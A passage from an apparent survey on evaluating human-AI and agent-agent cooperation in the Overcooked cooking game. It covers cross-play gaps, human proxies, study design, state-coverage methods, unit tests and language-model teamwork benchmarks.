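Each agent earns 200 with its own partner. The cross-play score is the mean of the mixed pairs, (20 + 180 + 40) / 3 = 80, and the gap is 200 − 80 = 120.

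No pair scored close to the mean of 80. A and C do almost as well together as with their own partners, so they may share a convention, while B does badly with both. Training only A and C would have given a gap of 20, and training only A and B would have given 180. The standard deviation of the three mixed scores is 87, which shows that the mean is not typical, but only the full table shows which agents are compatible.

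The mean also depends on which cells it includes. Averaging all nine cells gives 120 instead of 80, so a paper should state that it left out the familiar pairs. It should also report the scores alongside the gap, because agents that never serve a soup have a gap of zero.

Gessler and colleagues ran this test with ten self-play agents in each of the original kitchens. The margins are standard deviations.

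| Layout | Own partner | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 ± 2 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 ± 1 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 ± 72 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 ± 70 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 ± 57 | 104 |

The gap averages 57 points over the five layouts, but it is almost zero in two of them and above 100 in two others. In Counter Circuit, most mixed pairs scored poorly or failed completely. A study that used only the two layouts with almost no gap could not show that a new method helps with unfamiliar agents, because the method would have almost no room to improve on self-play's cross-play score.

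Gessler and colleagues argue that agents that can't cooperate with other runs of their own method are unlikely to cooperate with people. Success with other runs doesn't show that agents will cooperate with people, though, because all the runs may share a habit that people lack. For example, two agents that use only the top pot in Asymmetric Advantages can cooperate well with each other and still fail with a person who uses both pots.

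Researchers can make the test harder by choosing a wider variety of unfamiliar partners. Strouse and colleagues used three groups: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents that differed in skill and network design, and a few untrained agents. They tested fictitious co-play and a version of it that trained only with fully trained partners. The table gives mean deliveries in 540 steps.

| Test partners | Fictitious co-play | Without less-trained partners |
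|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The difference is largest when the partners are untrained agents. These partners contribute little, so the test mostly measures whether an agent can cook alone with a partner in the way. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the test also favours fictitious co-play, which had practised with other untrained agents of the same kind.

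### Why a human proxy is a weak examiner

A human proxy doesn't learn to work around an agent's habits as a person would. An agent that doesn't adjust to its partner therefore scores lower with a proxy than with a person who has had a few minutes to get used to it.

The proxy also plays badly in situations that its recordings don't cover. An agent with an unusual but efficient plan may lead the proxy into such a situation and lose points because of the proxy's mistakes.

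Proxies are usually trained on few recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained their test clone for Forced Coordination on three recordings, which contain at most six people, and Strouse and colleagues divided five recordings per layout between two clones. Some methods have nevertheless been tested with no other kind of partner. Trivedi and colleagues, for example, measured how well MIMIC cooperates only by pairing it with proxies.

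The most serious problem arises when an agent has trained with a clone similar to its test partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, the paper that introduced GAMMA, warns that such an agent can easily exploit the test partner, so its score may not indicate how well it would do with people. Training the two clones on separate recordings doesn't fully prevent this. They typically have the same input features, the same kind of network and the same rule for getting unstuck, so they may share weaknesses. For example, if both give way too readily, an agent that never gives way will score well with each.

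The GAMMA researchers therefore didn't rely on the proxy to judge agents trained on human data. In their simulations, the human-adapted agent ended up scoring no higher with the proxy than the agent trained with a plain clone, but it scored far higher with people in Counter Circuit.

A proxy is still useful as a first check because it follows the same rules with every agent, while a person may get bored or improve with practice. Researchers can also run far more games with it. Testing agents from five training runs for 100 games in each of the two starting positions on five layouts takes 5,000 games. At 40 seconds per game, a person would need about 56 hours to play them, and that covers only one kind of agent. Strouse and colleagues used their artificial test partners to decide which agents to try with people.

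Testing with a proxy cloned from recordings of people works best for finding obvious failures and for comparing versions of an agent that has never trained with a clone. Training several proxies on different splits of the recordings would show how much the result depends on the few people in each split.

### Designing a study with people

Researchers can have each participant play with every agent or assign a separate group to each agent. Carroll and colleagues used separate groups, while Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play with agents from every training method. Having the same people play with every agent usually gives a more precise comparison because players differ so much in skill.

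Suppose skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each person's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 15. If a separate group of 20 people plays with each agent, one game per person, the difference between two agents' mean scores has a standard error of 10.6 points. If the same 20 people play once with each agent, their skill cancels out and the standard error falls to 4.7.

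To benefit from having the same people play with every agent, the analysis has to pair each person's scores. Zhang and colleagues had participants play with all six agents but compared the scores using Welch's *t*-test, which treats the two sets of games as coming from different people. They did use a paired test for the ratings.

Using the same people to test each agent can bias the comparison because they improve with practice. In the GAMMA study, scores rose with the number of games played, and about half of the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices. If everyone played with agent A first and agent B second, and practice added 10 points, B would score 10 points higher even if the two agents were equally good.

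A random order removes this advantage on average. Counterbalancing removes it more reliably because each agent appears equally often in each position. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a study that counterbalanced the order and also hid which method controlled the partner. But someone who has just learned to go clockwise with A may still start badly with B if B goes the other way. Practice before the test can at least reduce the time people spend learning the controls. Strouse and colleagues gave each person a tutorial and a solo practice game.

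Carroll and colleagues had every participant play the layouts in the same order. This kept the comparison between agents fair, but score differences between layouts may partly reflect practice.

Testing a single trained copy of each agent is also risky, because that copy may be unusually good or bad. Zhang and colleagues trained eight copies with each method and drew one at random for each participant.

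Online studies also suffer from network delay. At ten steps per second, a delay of 200 milliseconds puts a player two steps behind. Shih and colleagues limited their online recruitment to the United States and Canada for this reason. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh avoided the problem by running the agents on the participants' own computers. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents software that can run the whole game in the browser. For games between people, the software uses a technique from online video games in which each computer predicts the other player's next input and corrects the game if the prediction was wrong.

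Sarkar and colleagues also had eight people play in person with a skilled human who had practised adapting to different styles. This gives an idea of what a good partner can achieve, but the eight had more practice by then because they had already played with all the agents.

### Ratings beside scores

A team can score well even when the human does most of the work, so many studies also ask people what they thought of their partner. Strouse and colleagues asked participants which partner they preferred after every two games. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with one trained in a population, but they significantly preferred the clone-trained agent (*p* = .003).

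An agent that follows a fixed convention can fail in cross-play and still get good ratings from human partners. Li and colleagues tested several agents with 130 people and found that MEP got good ratings on one layout because it always went anticlockwise, which people found easy to adapt to.

People also care about things that don't affect the score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let 116 people play with three versions of the same agent. With one version, people could choose whether the agent should favour or avoid filling pots and delivering dishes. With another, they could see these settings but not change them, and with the third, the settings were hidden.

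After each round, participants rated the partner on a 21-level scale. With the score and the settings held equal, they rated the controllable partner 1.55 points more effective than the one with hidden settings, slightly more than the roughly 1.25 points added by an extra soup delivery. Seeing the settings without being able to change them made the partner seem more predictable but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Ratings can't replace scores because they also depend on whether participants can control the partner.

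### Changing only the agent's speed

People take far fewer actions per second than the game allows, whereas most artificial partners act at every step. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (2026), Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested how much this matters by changing only the speed of one self-play policy. The policy acted at every frame in the first study, and in the second it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of people playing together.

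Different people took part in each study, and everyone played 20 games. The researchers compared the human-AI teams with 62 pairs of people and with teams of two AI agents. Their main measure was the human-AI team's score divided by the score of the better comparison team, so a value above 1 means the human-AI team outscored both.

| | AI at full speed | AI at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| People who played with the AI | 91 | 85 |
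| Score relative to the better comparison team | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within the human-AI team | 1.27 | 1.39 |

At full speed, the human-AI teams scored far lower than the pairs of people and the AI teams. The researchers counted how often each partner filled pots, put soup in dishes and delivered it, and people did more of every task than the AI. At human speed, the AI concentrated on the onions and the people on the dishes, and the work was more evenly balanced (*p* < .001). The human-AI teams still scored lower than the pairs of people (*p* = .04) and the AI teams (*p* = .03).

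The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 overstates the improvement because the comparison changed as well. The AI-only teams had a large lead at full speed but lost it at human speed. A human-AI team that made 10 soups would have a ratio of about 0.13 if the best comparison team made 77, and about 0.75 if it made 13. Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the AI didn't improve the team's overall performance. Slowing the AI most clearly affected how the partners divided the work.

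The researchers also excluded a different share of each sample, for reasons such as missing data or not doing the basic tasks: 10% of those who played with the fast AI, 22% of those who played with the slow one and 45% of those who played with another person. One inactive player probably ruled out a whole pair, which would explain part of the 45%. But the pairs that remained may have been unusually active, making them a tougher comparison.

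Roessling and colleagues point out that the policy had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so human partners were unlike those the fast AI had trained with. The experiment therefore can't separate two explanations: people may find a slower partner easier to work with, or the AI may play better when its partner keeps pace. Training the policy with partners of many speeds and repeating both studies would help separate them.

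In either case, speed can affect a comparison between agents. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people rarely move. Self-play agents never encounter such partners in training, but agents trained with clones or untrained partners do, so some of their advantage with people may come simply from being used to a partner who stands still.

### A reporting checklist

A reader needs the following information to interpret a kitchen score:

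- The score for each layout, with the recipe and the number of steps actually played. Carroll and colleagues ran their planners for 100 steps and multiplied the scores by four. For the lone cook in Cramped Room, who serves soups at steps 38 and 78, this would give 160 points instead of the 200 earned in a full game.
- Separate scores for both starting positions. In *Controllable Complementarity*, the human always had the right-hand room in Asymmetric Advantages and the left-hand room in Forced Coordination, so the results don't show how well the agents play those roles themselves.
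- The number of training runs, or seeds, and how the researchers chose the agents they tested. If they picked the best run, they should say so.
- The spread, labelled as a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether it covers games, training runs or people. For cross-play, this means publishing the full table.
- The expert team's score in the same layout over the same number of steps.
- The score of a single cook, measured by pairing the agent with a partner that stands still.
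- The origin of every test partner: how it trained, which recordings it learned from, whether someone picked it by hand, whether it has a rule for getting unstuck and how closely it resembles the agent's training partners.
- For studies with people, how the researchers recruited them, how much practice they had, the order of the agents, the agents' speed and the rules for excluding games. Researchers should fix those rules before they see any scores, since exclusions can decide whether a result is significant, as they did in the 2019 study.

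## Finding out why a team fails

In Coordination Ring, self-play agents that averaged 214 points with their own partners averaged only 96 with agents from other training runs. Gessler and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of such a drop, and each needs a different remedy:

- An agent may simply cook badly because its training went wrong. It needs better training or, if it is a clone, better recordings.
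- An agent may cook well, but only in situations it knows. A stranger who arrives two steps late can put it in a position it has never met, even if their plans fit together. It needs practice in more situations.
- The agents' conventions may clash, as when one circles clockwise and the other anticlockwise. At least one of them has to learn to adapt.

Poor skill can't explain most of the drop in the ring, because all ten agents scored around 200 or more with their own partners. The other two causes are harder to tell apart, since both can make competent agents score badly together.

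### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which agents fail together even though there is nothing they need to agree on. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of *N* buttons. One of 2*N* light bulbs lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

When Alice presses button *a*, bulb 2*a* lights up for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. Whichever button she presses, an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog. A Bob who knows this can always tell which animal it is, whichever Alice he is paired with.

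Agents from ten separately trained pairs scored well with their own partners and failed with new ones. Suppose one Alice always pressed button 3, so her Bob saw only bulbs 6 and 7 and learned what those two mean. A new Alice who prefers button 1 lights bulb 2 or 3, which Bob has never seen. If he guesses the meaning of each at random, he has a one in four chance of getting both right and the same chance of getting both wrong, so he averages zero points.

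The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb and then scored perfectly with all the other Alices.

Now suppose the bulb showed only which button Alice had pressed. Each pair would need a code, such as button 0 for a cat and button 1 for a dog, and another pair might use the reverse. Bob would learn nothing from practising with a random Alice, because her presses would carry no information. Wider practice therefore fixes unfamiliarity but not mismatched codes, which suggests a way to tell which problem is making a team fail in a kitchen.

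### Practising from a shared pool of positions

Gessler and colleagues applied this idea to the five original kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by a method they call state augmentation, which works as follows:

1. Let every agent play several games with every other agent.
2. Save every tenth state of these games in a shared pool. A 400-step game supplies about 40 states.
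3. Train each agent in self-play, starting every practice game from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. Empty the pool, refill it with games between the improved agents and continue. The experiment went through ten such rounds.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps. No agent trained with another, so two agents couldn't work out a convention by practising together.

| Layout | Cross-play, ordinary | Cross-play, augmented | Own partner, augmented | Gap, ordinary | Gap, augmented |
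|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 259 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 277 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 269 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 200 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 184 | 104 | 44 |

Strangers now did much better in the three kitchens where they had done badly, and no pair failed completely. Carroll and colleagues had built the original game to make coordination hard, but Gessler and colleagues conclude that it mainly tests state coverage, meaning how many of the possible situations an agent has met, and that it is unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination.

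The conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87%. It shrank by only 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, but these percentages understate the improvement because the augmented agents also scored higher with their own partners, which widens the gap. The augmented agents' cross-play scores are only 16 points below what ordinary agents score with their own partners in Coordination Ring, and 23 points below in Counter Circuit.

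Part of the remaining failure may come from a real clash of conventions. In Coordination Ring, about half of the augmented agents scored about the same as before with their own partners, while some found a faster routine worth around 300 points. If that routine works only when both cooks know it, wider practice won't make it work with a partner who doesn't.

The shared pool could also raise cross-play scores partly by making the agents more alike, without making any of them better at working with an unfamiliar partner. Suppose seven of the ten agents happen to circle clockwise early in training. Most positions in the pool would then have two cooks partway round clockwise, and continuing that way is often the quickest way to finish the soup. The other three agents practise from the same positions, so they may switch to clockwise too.

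Gessler and colleagues paired the augmented agents only with each other, so their results can't rule this out. One could test it by pairing them with ordinary self-play agents, or by training two groups with separate pools and pairing agents across the groups. Results from OvercookedV2, where players have to signal hidden recipes, are some evidence against the worry. Augmented agents in Grounded Coordination Simple scored 156 with their own partners and −17 with strangers, so sharing a pool did not give them a shared code. However, a single saved state can show which way two cooks are walking, so a shared pool may spread a walking direction more easily than a code.

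*ZSC-Eval* (2023) supports the broader criticism of the game. Its tests on nine layouts suggest that some are too simple to show how well agents cooperate with strangers, because they don't require enough different strategies. Differences between training methods became clearer when the researchers made the cooks depend on each other more often.

A small gap doesn't prove good coverage, either. Gessler and colleagues played against the agents on the 2019 project's demonstration page, including one trained with a clone. Even in Cramped Room, the agents often stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. If none of the agents in a cross-play test leaves plates around, the test can't reveal this weakness.

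### Situations with one right action

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott and colleagues looked for such weaknesses directly. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check that a piece of code gives the right output for a chosen input. Each of their tests puts a cook in a situation where any sensible person would know what to do and checks whether the cook does it within a time limit.

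The tests fall into three groups. In state tests, the right action is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In partner tests, it depends on what the partner is doing. Memory tests involve a partner whose behaviour becomes clear only over several steps.

| Group | Situation | Action that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | The cook is holding an item that is no use at the moment | Put it on a counter |
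| Partner | The partner is blocking a dispenser, but the item is also on a counter | Take it from the counter |
| Partner | Both cooks hold the same item and the partner is closer to using it | Put the item down |
| Memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

To write the tests, the researchers first brainstormed awkward situations, then watched trained agents and played with them to find more. They dropped situations where several actions would be reasonable. Each remaining situation has several versions with slightly different positions, because a learned agent may pass one and fail the next. Every score is the share of attempts that succeed, with 50 attempts per test.

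As a check, the researchers ran the tests on a hand-built planner, which lists the tasks to be done, picks one and works out a path. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

The planner, which scored 75%, has no memory apart from a rule for getting unstuck, yet it outscored learned agents with recurrent networks. A cook can evidently pass many of the memory tests by reacting sensibly to the current state, so a low score on them doesn't prove that an agent forgets.

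The most useful results for a cloned team come from an appendix. The researchers tested a version of the planner with settings fitted to human play and the best clone for each of their four new layouts. They also measured each one's average reward with 20 test partners, half of them clones and half planners.

| Cook | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
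| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The rewards differ by only 8%, but the planner passed almost four times as many state tests. Judged by reward alone, the two would look about equally good. The clone seems to do worse on the state tests because it lacks experience outside the recordings, which also lets small errors compound during a game.

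Knott and colleagues also tried a remedy like state augmentation. They trained agents by reinforcement learning with clones or planners as partners and started every practice game from a state in the human recordings. These "diverse starts" raised most test scores, but the average reward stayed level or fell, so average reward alone would have made a helpful change look useless or harmful. The full paper reports that average reward stayed level with cloned partners and fell with planners, while the published summary reports that it stayed level with one training partner and fell with 20.

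State augmentation, by contrast, raised the scores in the difficult kitchens. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Perhaps refilling the pool with the agents' own recent games keeps practice close to situations that matter for the score, while old human recordings may contain many positions the agents never reach.

Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) later adapted the unit tests for language models in *LLM-Coordination*. They picked 66 awkward situations from four cooperative games, 25 of them from Overcooked, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each, covering the state of the game, the partner's intentions and the best next action. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model at the time, answered over 80% of the questions about the state correctly but under 40% of those about the next action. Newer models have since replaced it, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

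In three of the five original kitchens, GPT-4-turbo playing with a copy of itself nevertheless scored at least as high as any other agent tested. The comparison is loose because most of the questions came from other games, but it again shows that an agent can score well and still give poor answers in awkward situations. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) also measures more than the score, using a benchmark with 22 kitchens and separate tests of whether an agent recognises when to adapt to its partner and chooses a reasonable way to do so.

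### Blocking states during training

Unit tests find weaknesses but don't remove them. Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train an agent with partners that have had to find detours. The method doesn't change the kitchen. It picks a state *s̃* from earlier games and penalises the partner for coming near it:

*R̃* = *R* − α / (‖*s*′ − *s̃*‖ + ε)

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ is the state just reached and α sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is between numerical descriptions of the two states, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With α = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1 points at distance 1 and about 1 point at distance 0.1. If there are several blocked states, the penalties add up.

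The partner receives a list of the blocked states and learns to cook without entering them. Blocking the only way to the dishes would produce a useless partner, so the method gradually learns to avoid blocking states when doing so lowers the expected score a lot. If blocking one state lowers the expected score by 3 points more than blocking another, the method ends up blocking it only about 5% as often.

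The main agent trains in the ordinary game, without penalties, partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. It isn't told which states the partners are avoiding. The table shows cross-play scores averaged over ten training runs.

| Layout | Plain self-play | Best of five other methods | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
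| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |

When the main agent practised only with copies of itself, its cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell to 38, so most of the gain comes from practising with partners that have blocked states. The method also has the main agent predict its partner's actions and occasionally makes partners act at random, but these evidently did little by themselves. The method's lead over others may be slightly inflated because the researchers tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen.

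In a study with 40 people, the agent scored highest in all five original kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery with its human partner. This makes it less likely that the method helps only with artificial partners.

Kang and colleagues did not compare state blocking with state augmentation, and their scores are not comparable with those of Gessler and colleagues. In Forced Coordination, plain self-play has a gap of 190 points in Kang and colleagues' study but 61 in Gessler and colleagues'. In Asymmetric Advantages, it earns about 500 points in the first study and 278 in the second. The size of a gap therefore depends on the training and test settings as well as the kitchen.

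The results also can't show whether unfamiliar situations or unfamiliar conventions caused the original failures, because a partner that takes a detour exposes the agent to new positions and new habits at once. In a fully visible game, the two problems overlap anyway. In Kang and colleagues' other test game, four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. Plain self-play scored 990 with familiar partners but 77 with strangers, while state blocking scored 957 with strangers. The agents can all see each other, so one that has met several conventions can notice where the others are heading and take the goal that is left.

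### Where to start with a cloned team

When a clone scores badly with an unfamiliar partner, the checks that are easiest to run should come first, because a clone that can't cook will also fail every test of cooperation.

| Check | Result to look for | Tried on clones? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch whether the clone moves | Long stretches in one position mean it is freezing | Yes |
| 2. Pair it with a clone of its recorded partner | A low score means poor skill | Yes, in similar pairings |
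| 3. Run unit tests | Failures show which situations it can't handle | Yes |
| 4. Start the familiar pair from positions reached with strangers | A sharp drop means the positions are a problem | No, extrapolated from agents trained on rewards |
| 5. Try partners that differ in one habit | A score that depends on the habit means a clash of conventions | No, extrapolated from agents trained on rewards |

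Freezing is the first thing to check for because people stand still so often. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the actions in its human data are "do nothing". It removes that action from its clones and also uses the rule for getting unstuck. Both fixes hide freezing, so this check works only without them.

The second check can end the search early. Agashe and colleagues report that clones paired with a human proxy scored 20.5 and 31 points in Forced Coordination, depending on the starting position, and 38 and 44 in Counter Circuit. These scores amount to one or two soups per game, even though the partner learned from the same kind of recordings.

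If the familiar pair cooks well and the unit tests don't identify the cause, the fourth check shows whether the problem is more likely to be the positions the stranger creates or the stranger's later behaviour. The familiar pair plays on from positions taken from the middle of failed games. If it normally earns 60 points in the last 200 steps but earns only 10 from these positions, the positions themselves are a problem. If it earns 55, it can handle them, and the stranger's later behaviour is the more likely cause.

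A low score here doesn't rule out a clash of conventions, because the clash may be what put the cooks in an unfamiliar position, such as meeting head-on in a corridor. The fifth check is worth running in either case. In Coordination Ring, it could use two simple scripted cooks that are identical except that one circles clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A clone that scores 150 with one and 20 with the other has a convention and can't switch to the other one.

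Remedies for agents trained on rewards don't carry over directly to clones. An agent trained on rewards can start from a strange position and learn by trial and error what works, but a clone needs someone to demonstrate it. The equivalent of state augmentation would be to start people from the difficult positions and record what they do. If the fifth check reveals a clash of habits, the new recordings should come from pairs with the other habit, and the clone's inputs must show which habit its partner is following.

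## What kitchen scores say about cooperative AI outside the game

How well a good score predicts cooperation outside the game depends partly on what the standard game leaves out. A team can pass every test in the cooking game without having learned anything about sharing a budget or finishing a month's work.

| Left out | In the kitchen | Conclusion a good score can't support |
|---|---|---|
| More than two agents | Two cooks | The method works in a team of ten, where someone has to divide the work |
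| Conflicting interests | Both cooks get the same points | The agent treats others fairly when their goals differ from its own |
| Talk | Cooks can't send messages | The agent can ask for help, explain a plan or keep a promise |
| Long projects | A game lasts about 40 seconds | The agent can keep a plan going for days and repair it |
| Physical control | "Interact" never slips or spills | A robot with the same plan could carry hot soup past a person |
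| Partners who learn or deceive | Most artificial test partners are fixed, and none gains by lying | The agent copes as a partner changes, or notices a false signal |
| Costly mistakes | An error costs time or points | The agent is safe where one error can do lasting harm |

Some versions of the game are somewhat closer to cooperation outside it. OvercookedV2, for example, deducts points for wrong soups, and human partners learn during a test. But the games are still much shorter than many tasks outside the kitchen. *MAC-Bench* (2026) gives teams up to two hours for each of its 48 business and software tasks.

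Average scores can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a team earns 200 points in 99 games out of 100 and nothing in the other. Its mean is 198, which looks excellent. If that one failure represented a patient who got the wrong drug, the mean would be the wrong measure of the team's performance.

### What a small game is good for

The kitchen's main advantage is that repeating a test takes little computing and time. Gessler and colleagues could run 500 test episodes for each of ten agents in every layout. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested language-model agents on more realistic jobs, such as sharing a computing budget. Running 74 of its scenarios once, with one kind of team, takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Running every kind of team one after another takes about 370 hours.

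Good play is also easier to define in the kitchen than in most real projects, where nobody knows the best possible outcome. Counting the steps in Cramped Room is enough to work out that a lone cook earns 200 points.

Researchers can also see everything a cook does, pause the game, move one onion and resume play. With this control, they could trace many apparent coordination failures to poor state coverage, or change only an agent's speed. People can play in the same kitchen as the artificial partners after a few minutes of practice.

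For these reasons, the game is better for testing explanations than for certifying agents. Agents in the game share a goal and can see their partners, so if a method fails there, anyone who wants to use it for harder teamwork should first find out why.

### Language models in the kitchen

Most of the agents in earlier sections trained in the kitchen. Language models can play without such training, so their scores might be better evidence of general ability. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave them a harder version of Forced Coordination. One agent has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, and the other has the pot, the oven and the delivery spot, so they have to pass items over a shared counter. They also have to talk, because only one knows the recipe.

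The 30 tasks fall into six levels according to how many cooperative actions they need. A team attempts each task ten times, with a time limit of one and a half times the shortest possible completion time. The table shows the success rates of four of the ten models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
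| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 64% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 70% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With five tasks per level, GPT-4o's last two figures represent one and two successes in 50 attempts. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level.

Because the tasks have a fixed order of work, Sun and colleagues could write down all the good action sequences and score partial progress against them. If a good sequence has *m* actions and the agent took *n*, of which *D* match the sequence in the right order, the agent's score is

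(1 + β²)*D* / (*m* + β²*n*)

with β = 0.95. An agent that does all ten required actions plus four useless ones scores 0.84. A request for help counts as correct if carrying it out would raise the partner's score.

Most of the larger models were better at answering requests than at making them. They also did well on the first cooperative action in a task but worse on later ones. When the researchers moved a later action to the start, most of the weakness disappeared. The models apparently had more trouble keeping track of a task than carrying out particular steps.

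*VS-Bench* shows models the kitchen as images and scales their returns so that a random player gets 0 and a near-ideal one gets 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.1 and o3 scored 15.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro both scored 10.1, and the other eleven models scored between −0.5 and 2.0. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the best at recognising what was in the kitchen, with 72.9% accuracy, but scored −0.5, so poor visual recognition can't fully explain the low scores.

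Those models are now old, and nobody appears to have published scores for current ones on the original Collab-Overcooked tasks. The closest recent results are from *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models in 20 three-dimensional kitchens. The model receives a view of the kitchen from above and picks an action and a target cell for one cook at a time. The game handles the walking and pauses while the model generates its response.

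GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 28 of the 80 orders (35.0%). A scripted player that knew every station's location completed 21.3%. Each model played each kitchen once, with little time for reasoning, so 35% may understate what GPT-6 Astra can do.

The result is weak evidence of how well a model would work with a stranger, though, because one model chose the actions of both cooks and received a description of what the other cook was currently doing. Jiao and colleagues distinguish this from working out what an independent partner intends.

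### Larger teams and separate users

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game. The tasks allow 25 to 55 rounds, and the agents have different skills and starting places. In one task, lumberjacks work in the forest and miners in the mountains, and both have to get their materials to a crafter who makes a pickaxe. Agents can't see each other's reasoning or past actions, so they coordinate by chat.

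Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the 100 main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20.0%. All four are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so these results don't establish how many of the tasks current models can complete.

Teamwork clearly helped in this game. A single Gemini agent with every role and item solved 28.6% of the tasks, and a team without chat solved 22.9%. These percentages match 10 and 8 tasks out of 35, so they probably come from a smaller set of tasks, of which the ordinary team solved 19. An agent that could read all messages and direct the others raised that total slightly, to 21.

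Shu and colleagues also used a language model to trace which actions contributed to each success. They report that, on average, less than a third of Gemini's actions did, but this average counts each failed task as zero. In the tasks Gemini completed, about 61% of its actions contributed, so the low average partly reflects its failure rate.

Agents in AgentWorld share a goal, but in *Worse Together* each agent serves a different user, and the users compete. Paliskara and colleagues ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared a team of separate agents to a single agent, called a coordinator, that serves every user. The table gives the results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order, when team members could message each other.

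| Shared resource | What the percentage measures | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

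In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or made a group booking in which one user had a particular request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

One agent beat a team in *Worse Together* but lost to a team in AgentWorld. A lone agent in AgentWorld presumably gets only one action per round, while a team gets one for each member. The coordinator in *Worse Together* loses less by working alone, and it sees every request together. In that respect it resembles a model of the joint move in the kitchen.

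Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's score rose to 95% when its agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, follow up on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84%, apparently without the same instructions.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) also had agents act for different people, employees who wanted to exchange books. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about what their users liked. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Different interests alone therefore don't explain the poor results in *Worse Together*.

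### Familiar failures and new ones

Several of these failures, including idleness, also occur in kitchens. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, or fewer than two agents in a team of sixteen. In the simplified kitchen that penalized moving, one agent also left the work to the other, but a two-player game can't show how the problem grows with team size.

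Agents can also act on old information. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 games, compared with 46% for replaying them without this rule. In AgentWorld, Shu and colleagues classified 38% of communication errors as stale or repeated messages. A cook makes a similar mistake when it fetches an onion for a pot that its partner has just filled.

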